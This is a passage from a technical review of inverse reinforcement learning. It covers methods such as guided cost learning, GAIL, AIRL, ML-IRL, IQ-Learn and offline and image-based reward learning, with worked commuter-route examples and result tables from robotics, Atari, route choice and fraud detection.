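| Network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One number per move | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Network and one number per move | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Most of the improvement in finding the single best route came from a table of rewards with one number per move. Replacing the linear reward with the network gained less than one percentage point, while using the table gained about four. Adding the network to the table gained another 1.0 points for cars and 1.6 for two-wheelers. The network contributed more to the predicted probabilities. With the table alone, the average negative log-likelihood for cars was 26.7, far worse than the linear reward's 3.9, and adding the network lowered it to 2.9. The table has no information about new roads, but with 110 million training trips, most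 roads that people use have some data.

The table also needed a prior, so the researchers penalised the absolute size of its numbers, which corresponds to a Laplacian prior. The largest numbers often occurred where the map was wrong. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for driving through it. This reward corrects the map error, but such a correction cannot be distinguished from a drivers' preference by the likelihood alone.

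The choice of likelihood mattered less than the choice of reward family. With the same combined reward, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning matched 50.3% of car routes and the maximum-entropy model matched 50.1% (p = 0.051). All the trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so some demonstrations probably reflect routes that Google Maps had suggested.

### Smaller and more readable rewards

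Few data sets are as large as Google's, and two papers from 2026 argue for rewards with more built-in structure. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the network with a distance:

$$r(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, d(\phi(s), \theta)^2.$$

The parameters $\theta$ describe an ideal set of feature values, and the reward falls as a state's features get further from it. The distance $d$ can be Euclidean or hyperbolic. Hyperbolic space is curved, and the volume around a point grows exponentially with distance. With hyperbolic distance, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so the reward can express interactions between features without a separate parameter for each interaction.

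On Objectworld, the hyperbolic rewards had a lower EVD than the linear reward and the network, particularly when the grid contained many objects. They fit this benchmark well because the best cells are those close to both relevant colours. They would fit Binaryworld poorly, because its reward is flat over most patterns and then jumps, and a function that falls away from one ideal point cannot take that shape.

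Rusu and colleagues also modelled visitors to a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art, using their distances to 13 exhibits and their position in the room. The hyperbolic reward, with 15 parameters, predicted the visitors' paths better than a network with 1,601. The researchers had only 26 trajectories and tested on four of them, so the result shows little about museum visitors in general, but it fits the pattern from Objectworld, where the network needed more demonstrations than a method with stronger assumptions.

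*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) returns to a weighted sum of features so that analysts can see why an action scores highly. The demonstrators are fraudsters on Ant International's payment platform. The features include hand-built combinations of what just happened and what the fraudster does next, such as switching cards but keeping the same device after a rejected payment. A neural network chooses the next payment, but the reward that trains it is linear, so each feature's contribution is its weight times its value.

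The learned reward highlighted a sequence in which someone quickly retries the same amount on several cards, then tries a lower amount. A rule based on this pattern matched 3.95% of fraudulent payment histories and 0.25% of legitimate ones. He and colleagues also used the policy to generate artificial fraud for training Ant's main fraud detector, which raised the detector's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks fraudulent payments above legitimate ones, by 0.39 percentage points. When the reward did not include the conjunctions, the artificial fraud lowered the AUC by 0.26 points.

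These tests support including the interactions, but they don't compare the linear reward with a neural one, and they measure how useful the generated payments are rather than how accurate the reward is. The method also had to simulate part of the environment, because the records only show how the platform responded to payments that fraudsters made. He and colleagues adapted the platform's risk-control system to predict its responses to the payments the policy generates.

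## Fitting the reward when the dynamics are unknown

Soft value iteration needs the probability of every transition and a list of states short enough to sweep through. A robot arm meets neither requirement. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and dividing each into only ten steps gives $10^{14}$ states. Rawat and Rust point out that, in the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables under any algorithm. The transition probabilities are also unknown in a task such as pouring almonds from a cup, because nobody has a formula for how the almonds slide out. But an engineer can run the arm, record what happens and estimate the normaliser from the recordings.

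### Estimating the normaliser from samples

Suppose a sampler produces trajectory $\tau$ with known probability $q(\tau)$. Importance sampling estimates the normaliser from $M$ sampled trajectories:

$$\hat{Z} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(R(\tau_j;\theta))}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ keeps trajectories that the sampler produces often from counting too much. The estimate is correct on average for any sampler that can produce every trajectory, but it can be very noisy.

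For example, with both weights at zero, each of the commuter's three routes adds $e^0 = 1$ to the normaliser, so $Z = 3$. Suppose a sampler picks route A with probability 0.50, B with 0.49 and C with 0.01. A sampled trip counts as 2 if it uses A, 2.04 if it uses B and 100 if it uses C. With ten samples, the estimate of $Z$ has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 3.1. About 90% of the time, none of the samples use route C and the estimate is close to 2. A single trip on C raises it to about 12.

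These errors carry over to the gradient. If the ten samples are five trips on A and five on B, the estimated expected counts are 4.95 tolls and 5.05 ferries, while the model's true expected counts are 6.67 of each. The estimated gradient is (2.05, −1.05) instead of (0.33, −2.67), so the fit mostly raises the toll weight when it should mostly lower the ferry weight.

Worse, the estimated log-likelihood no longer has a maximum. Adding 1 to both weights adds 11 to the total reward of the commuter's ten trips, because the one trip on C has both a toll and a ferry. It adds only 10 to $10 \log \hat{Z}$, because no sampled trip uses C. Each such increase therefore raises the estimated log-likelihood by 1, and it can be repeated without limit.

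The best sampler picks each trajectory with probability proportional to $\exp(R(\tau;\theta))$. When the reward weights are zero, it picks each of the three routes with probability 1/3, so every sample contributes 3 to the estimate and even one sample gives the exact answer. But this sampler is the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, which value iteration was supposed to find.

### Guided cost learning

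Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, trained the sampler and the reward together. Earlier sample-based methods had kept the sampler fixed. Relative entropy IRL used a uniform one, and path integral IRL sampled near the demonstrations. Guided cost learning instead repeats these steps:

1. Start with a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the controller and add the new trajectories to a pool.
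3. Update the reward network, using the demonstrations and the pool.
4. Improve the controller on the new reward, limiting how much its behaviour changes, and return to step 2.

Step 3 follows the usual gradient, with a weighted average over the pool in place of the exact expectation:

$$\nabla \ell(\theta) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla R(\tau_i;\theta) - N \sum_{j} \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k} \nabla R(\tau_j;\theta), \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(R(\tau_j;\theta))}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

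Since the pool holds trajectories from many controllers, $q$ is the average of their probability densities. Step 4 includes an entropy bonus, which moves the controller towards the best sampler. This step fits simple linear models of the motion to the latest trajectories, so it doesn't require a model of the robot's physics.

With small batches, Finn and colleagues often saw the objective become unbounded, as in the commuter example. They prevented this by adding the sampled demonstrations to the pool. Computing the weights then requires the probability density of the demonstrations, which is unknown, so they approximated it with a Gaussian.

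The researchers also found that penalising the size of the network's weights was often not enough to prevent overfitting. They added one penalty for sudden changes in cost along a trajectory and another for costs that rise during a demonstration. The second penalty encodes the assumption that the demonstrator makes steady progress towards a goal. The fitted reward therefore depends on the designers' assumptions as well as the likelihood.

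The researchers first tested guided cost learning on three simulated tasks: steering around obstacles in two dimensions, reaching past obstacles with a three-link arm, and pushing a peg into a hole with a seven-joint arm. The reward network took the raw state as input and had between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters. For each task, they generated 20 to 32 demonstrations from a policy trained on a known cost. Guided cost learning could generally learn harder tasks than the two fixed-sampler methods. Giving those methods more samples rarely helped, because the extra samples came from the same distribution.

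They then recorded 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by guiding a PR2 robot's arm by hand. One task was to place a plate gently into a slot in a dish rack, and the network's input was the position and velocity of the gripper relative to the slot. The researchers had tried a hand-written cost function for this task, but it made the robot move too aggressively and crack a plate.

The other task was to pour almonds into a cup. The network received the gripper's position and velocity, plus visual features learned from camera pictures by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. The position of the target cup was available only through these features.

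| Task and form of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, keeping its controller | Guided cost learning, new controller trained on its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, simple quadratic | 0% | 0% | – |

The percentages are success rates. The simple quadratic cost failed completely on the almonds, so the network was necessary. When the researchers moved the cup and trained a new controller on the learned cost, the controller succeeded only 34% of the time (last column). Running the whole method again for the new position, with the same demonstrations, worked much better. Finn and colleagues conclude that the costs for complex motions explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost. This solves the robotics problem but gives up the main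 advantage of IRL over copying the demonstrations.

### The same gradient from a classifier

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which produces artificial data, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an item is real. The generator is trained to make its output harder to distinguish from real data. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, prove that sample-based maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to a GAN whose discriminator receives the generator's density as an input.

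In this equivalence, the demonstrations are the real data and the sampler is the generator. If the demonstrations have density $p(\tau)$ and the sampler produces equally many trajectories with density $q(\tau)$, the best possible classifier outputs $p/(p+q)$. Replacing the unknown $p$ with the maximum-entropy model $\exp(R)/Z$ gives

$$D(\tau) = \frac{\exp f(\tau)}{\exp f(\tau) + q(\tau)}, \qquad f(\tau) = R(\tau;\theta) - \log Z.$$

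The discriminator maximises the average of $\log D$ over the demonstrations plus the average of $\log(1-D)$ over the samples. Its gradient with respect to the reward parameters is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[\nabla R] - \big(\mathbb{E}_{p}[D\,\nabla R] + \mathbb{E}_{q}[D\,\nabla R]\big).$$

If the discriminator also learns $\log Z$ as a parameter, it converges to the value where $\mathbb{E}_{p}[D] + \mathbb{E}_{q}[D] = 1$. The part in brackets is then an average of $\nabla R$ over the demonstrations and samples together, weighted by $D$. This is the guided cost learning gradient with the demonstrations added to the samples, except that the current model, rather than a fitted Gaussian, estimates the density of the demonstrations.

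The generator's objective matches too. Training the sampler to maximise $\log D - \log(1-D)$ means maximising the average of $f(\tau) - \log q(\tau)$ over its own trajectories. This average is the expected reward plus the sampler's entropy, minus a constant, as in step 4.

### GAIL keeps only the policy

Including $q$ in the discriminator's formula allows the method to learn a reward rather than only imitate the expert. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) leaves $q$ out. Its discriminator is an ordinary classifier that takes a state and an action and outputs $D(s,a)$ directly. GAIL trains the policy to choose actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

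GAIL matches occupancy measures, which list how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. As *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a regularised reward and then training a policy on it is equivalent to matching occupancy measures directly. The choice of regulariser determines how to measure the mismatch. For GAIL's regulariser, *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the objective as

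$$\min_\pi \; D_{JS}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are the occupancy measures of the policy and the expert, and $H$ is causal entropy. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become easier for a classifier to tell apart.

Matching the recorded occupancy measure exactly would be a mistake. Ho and Ermon point out that a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most state-action pairs in a large environment, so an exact match would prevent the policy from ever visiting them. A classifier network can give similar outputs for similar states, so the policy doesn't have to avoid a state just because it isn't in the demonstrations.

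The commuter example shows why GAIL leaves no reusable reward. Suppose an untrained policy chooses each route a third of the time, and both kinds of discriminator are as accurate as possible:

| Route | Commuter's share | GAIL output, untrained policy | GAIL output, matching policy | $f$, either policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.64 | 0.5 | −0.51 |
| B | 30% | 0.47 | 0.5 | −1.20 |
| C | 10% | 0.23 | 0.5 | −2.30 |

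GAIL's output is a useful training signal at first, but it distinguishes less between routes as the policy improves. Once the policy matches the commuter, every route gets 0.5, and a new agent trained on that signal would not learn to prefer one route to another. The structured discriminator represents the policy's probability separately from $f$, so $f$ keeps the commuter's preferences. It equals the fitted reward minus $\log Z$, and $\log Z$ is the same for all routes.

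*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* doesn't count GAIL as a full IRL method. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that Ho and Ermon cared only about the policy, deliberately skipped the IRL step, and did not analyse the learned reward.

### AIRL and rewards that transfer

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the structured discriminator but applied it to single moves. Their method is known as AIRL, and its discriminator is

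$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

When the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5, so $f$ equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is again the trivial estimator. It includes the value of everything that follows the action in the old environment, so it may be wrong if the environment changes, for example when a new bridge opens.

AIRL therefore splits $f$ into a reward and a shaping term:

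$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

If the outcome of every action is certain, the log-probability of the expert's action is $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which has the same form. The function $h$ can therefore absorb the soft value, leaving the reward in $g$. This works because $g$ cannot depend on the action. If it could, it might absorb the shaping as well without worsening the fit. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a state-only $g$ recovers a true state-only reward up to a constant. The states must also be sufficiently linked, which rules out environments like the chessboard grid.

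Fu and colleagues recovered the reward up to a constant in small MDPs where it was unambiguous. They also tested whether rewards learned in one simulated environment could train a policy in another with different dynamics. In one pair of environments, the demonstrator is a four-legged robot, and the learner is a similar robot with some of its legs disabled. The learner has to find a new way of walking, so copying the demonstrator's movements is little use. Fu and colleagues report that AIRL's rewards transferred well, while rewards from unmodified IRL methods tended to be brittle and GAIL provided no reward to transfer.

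A reward that transferred well could still fall short of the true reward. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) report that the disabled robot scored 130 when trained on AIRL's reward and 320 when trained on the true reward.

Adversarial training can also be unstable. Zeng and colleagues left AIRL out of their results on standard imitation tasks because it performed poorly even after considerable tuning. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how AIRL's transferable rewards interact with the algorithm that trains the policy, and proposes a hybrid method to improve transfer.

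### Maximum likelihood as a two-level problem

Zeng and colleagues returned to the likelihood itself and developed a method called ML-IRL, which needs neither a classifier nor importance weights. They write the fit as one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t;\theta) + H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

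The upper level adjusts the reward to make the expert's actions more probable. The lower level finds the soft-optimal policy for that reward. Discounting the log-probabilities makes the intermediate values cancel on average, so the gradient is again a difference between the expert and the model:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big].$$

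This formula doesn't contain the transition probabilities, so we can estimate it from expert and policy trajectories alone. For a linear reward, Zeng and colleagues prove that the problem is the Lagrangian dual of maximum causal entropy IRL with discounting over an infinite horizon. Any stationary point, where the gradient is zero, is then a global maximum.

Solving the lower level completely before each reward update would be slow. The single-loop algorithm makes only one improvement to the policy each time:

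1. Compute the soft Q-values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Set the new policy's probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these Q-values.
3. Take one trajectory from the expert and one from the new policy.
4. Add up the discounted reward gradients along each trajectory and subtract the policy's total from the expert's.
5. Take a small step in that direction and return to step 1.

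For example, if the commuter's sampled trip uses A and the model's uses B, step 4 gives (1, −1), which raises the toll weight and lowers the ferry weight. One pair of trips gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, but at zero weights the average over many pairs is (0.03, −0.27), a tenth of the earlier gradient for ten trips.

Guided cost learning reweights its samples to correct for an imperfect sampler. ML-IRL doesn't, so its gradient is biased whenever the policy lags behind the reward. It controls this bias by changing the reward slowly enough for the policy to keep up. With $K$ iterations and a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, the average lag and the average squared gradient both shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt{K}$.

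The proof has two main assumptions. Under every policy, the distribution of states must settle quickly into a long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the starting state. The reward's gradient must also be bounded and change smoothly with the parameters. A network of $\max(0,x)$ units violates the smoothness condition because its gradient jumps where a unit switches on.

For non-linear rewards, the result only guarantees a stationary point, which can be a poor fit. The tiny network in the previous section could get stuck at such a point, and the guarantee would still hold.

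Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on five simulated robots, giving it one expert trajectory for each. The better of its two versions, one with a state-only reward and one with a state-action reward, achieved between 84% and 101% of the expert's score. The range was 77% to 98% for f-IRL, a method by Ni and colleagues that fits a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. The two methods differed more when the learner had disabled legs:

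| What the learner received | AIRL | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state-only | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fitted on the intact robot | 130.3 | 156.5 | 187.7 | 320.2 |
| Intact robot's demonstration, with reward fitted on the disabled robot | −5.4 | 188.9 | 221.5 | 320.2 |

ML-IRL had the highest score in both tests, but its transferred reward achieved only 59% of the true reward's score. Good policy performance in the original environment therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well a reward transfers.

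### What a global maximum guarantees

*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee from stationary points to global maxima for networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units, random starting weights and fixed output weights. When $m$ is very large, training changes each hidden unit only slightly, so the network behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters. The objective is then almost concave, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a stationary point is close to a global maximum.

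Zhang and colleagues also do not assume that the algorithm can compute soft Q-values accurately. They train a second network to estimate these values, updating it once for each change to the reward. This makes the guaranteed convergence very slow. Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes a number of steps proportional to $\epsilon^{-8}$, so halving the error takes up to 256 times as many steps.

The paper describes this as recovering the true reward, but the bound it proves is on the likelihood:

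$$L(\theta^*) - L(\tilde{\theta}) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the true parameters and $\tilde{\theta}$ the fitted ones. The commuter's three rewards in the earlier table all have a likelihood gap of zero, yet they lead to very different predictions about the new bridge. The result also assumes, as econometricians do, that the true reward of a reference action is known, but even with this assumption it doesn't bound the distance between the true and fitted rewards.

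Nor does the bound help in deciding how much data to collect. The required number of demonstrations is

$$\frac{2}{\epsilon^2 m^2 (1-\gamma)^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. With 1,000 hidden units, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.07, which is less than one demonstration.

The network in the experiments had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the policy was trained with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for ten episodes between reward updates. With one expert trajectory, the method scored 5,075 on a simulated running robot, compared with the expert's 5,098. The theorem doesn't explain this close match, because the network was small and the algorithm was different from the one in the theorem.

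### Reading the reward from a Q-function

Another way to avoid the inner loop is to learn the Q-function and calculate the reward afterwards. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, prove that for a fixed policy, every soft Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward, and vice versa. The reward is

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

The softmax of the Q-values gives the policy, so a single network represents both the policy and the reward. The algorithm searches over Q-functions instead of alternating between rewards and policies.

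The calculation is exact if the Q-function is exact, but some errors in the Q-function change the reward without changing the predicted behaviour. Suppose a network learns the commuter's Q-values correctly at the start but overestimates both Q-values at the harbour by 1. The commuter's predicted choices stay the same, because they depend only on differences between Q-values in the same state. But the harbour's value is now −0.50 instead of −1.50, so the formula gives the harbour road a reward of −1 instead of 0. If the new bridge opens, this reward predicts that 52% of trips use the harbour road, compared with 75% for the original fitted reward.

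Zeng and colleagues similarly object that a learned Q-function does not satisfy the soft Bellman equation exactly and depends heavily on the environment's dynamics, so the reward calculated from it may not transfer. In their test with the disabled robot, IQ-Learn's transferred reward scored −1.0, compared with 187.7 for ML-IRL. On the intact robots, however, IQ-Learn imitated the expert far better than behaviour cloning and usually better than GAIL.

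### Learning only from old recordings

All algorithms that compare the expert with sampled trajectories need somewhere to run their policy. This is impossible if there is no simulator and experiments are too dangerous or expensive. Offline IRL uses only existing recordings, which include the expert's demonstrations and sometimes other behaviour.

The simplest approach is to estimate the transition probabilities from the recordings and use the resulting model as a simulator. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) warns that policy training can exploit errors in such a model. If the model wrongly predicts that an untried movement carries a robot forward with no effort, the policy will learn that movement. Many methods therefore add a penalty for entering states where the model is uncertain. According to *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025), the offline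 version of ML-IRL that Zeng and colleagues published in 2023 works this way.

Wei and colleagues instead estimate the reward and the transition model together. They assume that the expert plans with an internal model of the environment, so the expert's actions carry information about both. Because the expert's reward and beliefs about the environment cannot be separated from actions alone, they add a prior that favours models that predict the recorded transitions well, and compute a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

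When this prior is strong, the model has to be accurate where there are data but is unconstrained elsewhere. The objective rewards the expert's recorded trajectories and penalises the value that the learner obtains in the model, so the model comes to predict poor outcomes in unfamiliar situations. This protects the learner much as a hand-designed uncertainty penalty would. On simulated robots, the method outperformed the best existing offline IRL algorithms.

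Wei and colleagues also bound the difference between the learner's and the expert's total reward:

$$|J(\hat{\pi}) - J(\pi)| \le \frac{\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma (C+1) R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\,\epsilon_P}.$$

Here $\epsilon_\pi$ is the average negative log-probability of the expert's actions, and $\epsilon_P$ measures the transition model's error on the expert's data. $R_{\max}$ limits the size of the rewards plus an entropy term, and $C$ limits how much more often the learner can visit a state-action pair than the expert. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies the policy error by 100 but the model error by nearly 10,000. The model's accuracy therefore matters most in tasks with a long horizon.

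Park's method, BiCQL-ML, avoids both a transition model and a separate policy. It alternates between fitting a Q-function to the current reward and updating the reward. The obvious way to update the reward would be to follow the gradient of the likelihood,

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - \log \sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)).$$

But with the Q-function held fixed, this gradient is zero, because the reward affects the likelihood only by changing the Q-values. Suppose the current Q-values at the harbour are equal, so the model gives B a probability of one half. Raising the reward for B from 0 to 1 should make B more likely, but the probability remains one half until the Q-values are recomputed. Earlier methods follow a gradient that includes the derivative $\partial Q / \partial \theta$, which is zero when the Q-function is fixed.

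Park therefore replaces the likelihood gradient with a regression that moves the reward towards

$$Q(s,a) - \gamma \log \sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s',a')).$$

This is the formula that IQ-Learn uses, applied to one recorded transition at a time. On its own, it would add no new information about the reward. If the Q-function fits the current reward exactly and transitions are deterministic, the formula returns that same reward.

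The new information comes from conservative Q-learning, the offline algorithm that fits the Q-function. It adds a penalty that lowers Q-values in general and raises them for recorded actions:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)) - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

Apart from the factor $\alpha$, this penalty is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions. The likelihood therefore influences the reward indirectly, through the Q-function. The penalty applies to all the recordings, so if they include other people's behaviour as well as the expert's, it favours those people's actions too.

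Park proves that the alternation converges to a unique solution if applying both updates always brings any two different rewards closer together. This condition is demanding because, for a linear reward with $\gamma = 0.99$, a change in the reward can change the Q-values by up to 100 times as much, so the reward update may have to shrink changes by more than a factor of 100. The proof that the expert is optimal under the learned reward also assumes that the demonstrations determine the reward parameters, which they often don't.

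With one expert trajectory, BiCQL-ML outperformed behaviour cloning and two distribution-matching imitation methods on three of four simulated robots. ValueDICE, one of the distribution-matching methods, did slightly better on the fourth. Park did not compare BiCQL-ML with the offline version of ML-IRL. To score each learned reward, Park used soft actor-critic to train a new policy on it in the original environment, so the experiments don't show whether the rewards would work under different dynamics.

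## Rewards learned from images and video

A reward function for a simulated robot usually takes joint angles and speeds as input. Even for a humanoid, the input is only 376 numbers. A standard observation from an Atari video game is 28,224 numbers, from four consecutive frames of 84 × 84 pixels. The reward network has to learn from a handful of demonstrations to pick out the few facts that matter, such as where the ball is.

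With so many pixels as inputs, a classifier can tell expert frames from policy frames without learning anything about the task. A weighted sum of $n$ pixels can divide any $n+1$ frames into any two groups, provided that no frame is an exact weighted combination of the others. If an adversarial method compares 1,024 expert frames with 1,024 policy frames, a weighted sum of 28,224 pixels could separate them perfectly even if the labels were random. If the discriminator then outputs 0.01 for every policy frame, the training signal $\log D - \log(1-D)$ is −4.6 whatever the policy does, so the policy cannot learn from it.

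### AIRL on two video games

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) encountered this problem in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* when they applied AIRL to images. They used convolutional networks for the policy and the reward, and tested the method on two games. In Catcher, the player earns 1 point for each falling block caught with a paddle and loses 1 for each block missed. Enduro is an Atari racing game with steering, collisions, and scenery that changes colour over time. For each game, they recorded eight demonstrations from a policy trained on the true score.

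This basic version scored some points on Catcher. On Enduro it scored zero, the same as random play, while the expert scored over 400. The researchers then made three changes.

Tucker and colleagues first gave the discriminator more data. AIRL normally compares the demonstrations with the policy's latest 1,024 frames, which are easy to memorise. They instead used frames from several rounds of policy training, much as guided cost learning keeps a pool of old trajectories.

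After each discriminator update, the researchers also normalised the rewards, shifting and rescaling them to keep their mean and standard deviation fixed. They did this because the policy's training algorithm predicts future rewards from past ones, and these predictions go out of date as the reward network changes. Rescaling doesn't affect which policy is best, and neither does shifting if the policy cannot change how long an episode lasts. If it can, subtracting a constant from every reward makes longer episodes less valuable.

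Finally, they compressed the images with an autoencoder trained on frames from random play, and gave the reward network the compressed version. Conventional autoencoders often left out the ball, because a ball of four pixels covers only 0.06% of an 84 × 84 frame and omitting it hardly increases the average error. The new autoencoder assigns each pixel to one of a few classes, each with its own typical shade of grey, which suits simple games because they use few colours. In Pong, the new autoencoder reproduced the moving ball much more sharply than a conventional one with a similar average error.

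On Catcher, the best versions came close to the expert, although results varied a lot between runs. Most of the improvement came from the extra discriminator data, and the autoencoder made no difference. On Enduro, the versions with more data scored far fewer points than the expert, with or without the autoencoder. Their policies scored some points by accelerating and staying on the road, but had not learned to avoid other cars. Tucker and colleagues did not test reward normalisation separately, so its contribution is unknown.

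They also showed the discriminator new demonstrations from the same expert. If it attributes more than half of these frames to the policy, it has memorised the original demonstrations. More data greatly reduced this error in both games. On Enduro the autoencoder reduced it even more, and the error was lower with the autoencoder and 1,024 frames than with raw pixels and over 16,000 frames. Yet the amount of data affected the score more than the autoencoder did, so overfitting cannot fully explain the poor driving.

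Human demonstrations might have been harder to learn from than artificial ones. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on continuous control tasks and concluded that artificial demonstrations are not a good proxy for human ones.

### Visual differences that pass for reward

More data does not help if the expert's images really differ from the policy's in some irrelevant way. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* with a simulated robot arm that had to lift a red block. They collected 100 human demonstrations and used GAIL's discriminator, which received camera images, as the reward.

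The problem gets worse as the policy improves. Early on, a raised block is good evidence that a frame comes from a human. Once the policy raises the block as often as the human does, this evidence disappears, and the discriminator relies more on other differences. When the researchers put two irrelevant blocks on the table, the discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising the 100 starting arrangements in the demonstrations. Starting the policy's training episodes from the same arrangements removed this cue, and performance improved greatly.

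Their method, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each human and policy episode, before anything has happened. If the discriminator can tell the human frames from the policy frames, it must be using something irrelevant, so TRAIL reverses the training objective on these frames until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. The table shows the best average score within 12 hours of training, out of a maximum of 200. Both methods cut off episodes soon after they appear to succeed, which keeps successful frames rare in the policy's data.

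| Method | Red block only | With two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 165 | 30 |
| TRAIL | 155 | 180 |
| GAIL, no image distortion | 115 | 5 |
| TRAIL, no image distortion | 165 | 10 |

The last two rows leave out random changes to the brightness, colour and cropping of the training images. With the extra blocks, TRAIL failed without these changes, so it needed both remedies. TRAIL also cannot remove an irrelevant difference that only appears later in an episode. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that a discriminator that relies on irrelevant differences can lead the policy to states that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

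### Atari results since 2018

IQ-Learn, which calculates the reward from a Q-function, did much better on Atari than the early adversarial methods. With 20 demonstrations, it matched the expert on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout, while GAIL played about as badly as a random policy. These scores measure how well each method imitated the expert and don't show whether the learned reward would transfer.

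In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) used far less data on six other Atari games. They recorded an expert until it first lost a life and kept a tenth of that recording. VAIL, a version of GAIL that limits how much information the discriminator can use, averaged 0.37 times the expert's score. Their method, ILDE, averaged 5.33 times the expert's score and beat the expert on all six games.

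ILDE adds two rewards to VAIL's discriminator, one for reaching states unlike those the policy has recently visited and one for events that a model trained on the demonstration predicts badly. Without the discriminator, the average was still 4.71, so most of the improvement came from seeking novelty, which happens to earn points in these games. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The gains on simulated robots were smaller. The results show that an agent can play well after seeing very little of an expert, but they are weak evidence that it has inferred what the expert wanted. The games did not include Enduro. The next section covers T-REX, which learned Atari rewards from ranked demonstrations.

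### Frozen representations

Another way to cope with few demonstrations is to train a network on images beforehand, freeze it, and fit only a small reward function to its outputs. If the frozen network summarises each image in 50 numbers, a linear reward needs 50 weights instead of 28,224. This also makes it practical to compute a posterior over the weights, as a later section describes.

The almond-pouring robot in the previous section located the cup this way, using features from an autoencoder. Even untrained features can help. Żołna and colleagues put a small discriminator on top of a frozen convolutional network with random weights. With the two extra blocks on the table and early stopping, this setup outperformed behaviour cloning because random features make individual arrangements harder to memorise, but TRAIL still did clearly better.

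A frozen representation can also provide a reward without any fitting. If $\phi(o)$ is the representation of image $o$ and $g$ is a picture of the finished task, the reward can be the reduction in distance to the goal:

$$r(o_t, o_{t+1}) = \lVert \phi(o_t) - \phi(g) \rVert - \lVert \phi(o_{t+1}) - \phi(g) \rVert.$$

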